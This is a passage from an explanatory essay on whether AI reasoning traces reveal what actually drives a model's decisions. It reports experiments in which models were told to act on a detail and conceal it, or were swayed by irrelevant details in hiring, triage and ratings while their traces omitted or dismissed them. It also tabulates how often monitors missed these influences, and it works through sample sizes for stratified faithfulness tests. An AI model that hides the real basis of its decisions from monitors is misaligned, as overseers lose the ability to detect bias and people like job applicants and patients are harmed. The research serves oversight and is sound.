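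Detection was easier than it would be in ordinary use because the problems were too hard for the model. Any correct answer lacked a sound derivation, and a reader could see the gap. In ordinary use, a model might, for example, score a job applicant 7 out of 10, and there is no derivation to check that score against. The model can give reasons for a 7 whether or not an irrelevant detail raised the score from a 6.

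Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested decisions of this kind. They compared prompts that mentioned a detail in passing with prompts that told the model to act on the same detail and conceal it. They also added a system prompt that told the model to concentrate on relevant matters, as a developer might do to reduce bias. The monitor knew which detail to look for. The table shows the percentage of changed decisions in which the monitor detected the detail's influence. Where they tried two such system prompts, the table gives the lowest figure.

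| Task | Instructed to use the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing, with a prompt to focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62 | 16 | 5 |
| Ratings of essays, applicants, patients and poems | 68 | 57 | 25 |
| Choice of a programming library | 94 | 93 | 57 |

In a fourth task, the correct answers to the example questions were always in the same position. This pattern changed the models' answers to hard questions, but the monitor detected it in only 5 per cent of the changed answers from six of the models, compared with 75 per cent for the seventh, Grok 3 Mini. When the prompt stated which position was correct and included an instruction to hide it, the monitor detected the influence in 60 per cent of cases. Even when a question is hard, therefore, the trace may not reveal the influence of a cue that is easy to use.

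In the ratings, the monitor detected 46 per cent of the influences on hiring and 42 per cent of those on medical triage. The prompt to focus reduced these detection rates to 9 and 5 per cent. In some of the missed cases, the model mentioned the detail in its trace and dismissed it, but its rating still changed. A developer who added the prompt to make decisions fairer could conclude from the traces that it had worked.

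These results show that a good score on one set of tasks does not guarantee a good score on another. OpenAI's own evaluations scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on its combined measure, according to Duzan and Cooper Stickland. On the same measure, their four tasks scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 when the detail was mentioned in passing. The results do not refute the general reply, because the monitor did very well on programming libraries and a better monitor might do better elsewhere. For the Claude models, the monitor also had only summaries of the reasoning.

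OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower monitorability, which raises the same concern. As The Stack quotes it, the card attributes this partly to "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", some of them nearly empty. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code and concluded that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That is reassuring about long, difficult plots, but some decisions with serious consequences take little reasoning, so the risk could still apply to them.

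### Designing a better check

A developer can group test cases by the features most likely to lead to a shortcut. One useful feature is whether the model gives the same answer without a reasoning trace. METR sorted its clues this way. It called a clue trivial if the model was at least 99 per cent confident of its meaning without a trace, and counted it as requiring a trace if the confidence was 1 per cent or less. Other features include an answer in the prompt, an irrelevant personal detail, conflicting cues, and a decision where a mistake would have serious consequences.

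If 59 inputs from a stratum all produce faithful traces, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of that stratum's traces are unfaithful. If the rate were 5 per cent, the chance of drawing 59 faithful traces in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. If one trace in the sample is unfaithful, the number of inputs needed rises to 93.

If the developer wants all the limits to hold at once, it can divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among the strata. With ten strata, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the requirement rises to 104 clean results per stratum, or 1,040 in all. Lowering each limit from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would take 528 per stratum, or 5,280 in all.

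| Upper limit on unfaithful traces | One stratum | Each of ten, jointly | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 5,280 |

Choosing the inputs deliberately makes this practical. A developer drawing CVs at random would need about 11,800 to collect 59 from a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the test set. The chosen CVs must still differ from one another, because 59 samples of a single CV would show only how the model treats that CV.

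The calculation also assumes that the developer can tell a faithful trace from an unfaithful one. If a detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of faithful traces, a model whose traces are all faithful would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of producing 59 traces with no flags, so someone would have to review the flags by other means. If each input needs thirty runs with a detail and thirty without it, as in OpenAI's intervention evaluations, 1,040 inputs require 62,400 traces. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time on models with at most 31 billion parameters.

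Reporting the results by stratum takes almost no extra work once the developer has them. Giving each stratum's rate, margin of error and share of the test lets readers recalculate the average for a different use. The stratum with the worst result needs a second test on new inputs, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten strata all had a true rate of 10 per cent and each were tested on a sample of 59, the highest measured rate would typically be about 16 per cent.

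Stratifying helps only with features that the developer has thought of. If nobody suspects that a certain employer affects the model's assessment of a CV, those CVs will be mixed into a larger stratum, whose average will hide them. Duzan and Cooper Stickland therefore propose searching for the tasks, details and system prompts that make monitoring fail, and reporting the worst cases. Finding no failures this way would not set a numerical limit on how often they occur.

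The developer has to repeat the test after changing the system prompt as well as after further training. In the everyday choices, the prompt to focus made the influence of irrelevant details much harder to detect, even though the models' weights were the same and the details changed their choices almost as often as before.

Testing easy decisions directly may take fewer resources. A developer can remove the irrelevant detail from a job application, run the model again several times, and see whether the rating changes. This takes little computation when the reasoning is short, and it can reveal the bias even if the trace never mentions it. However, it works only for details the developer thinks to remove, and it shows that a detail mattered but not how the model used it.
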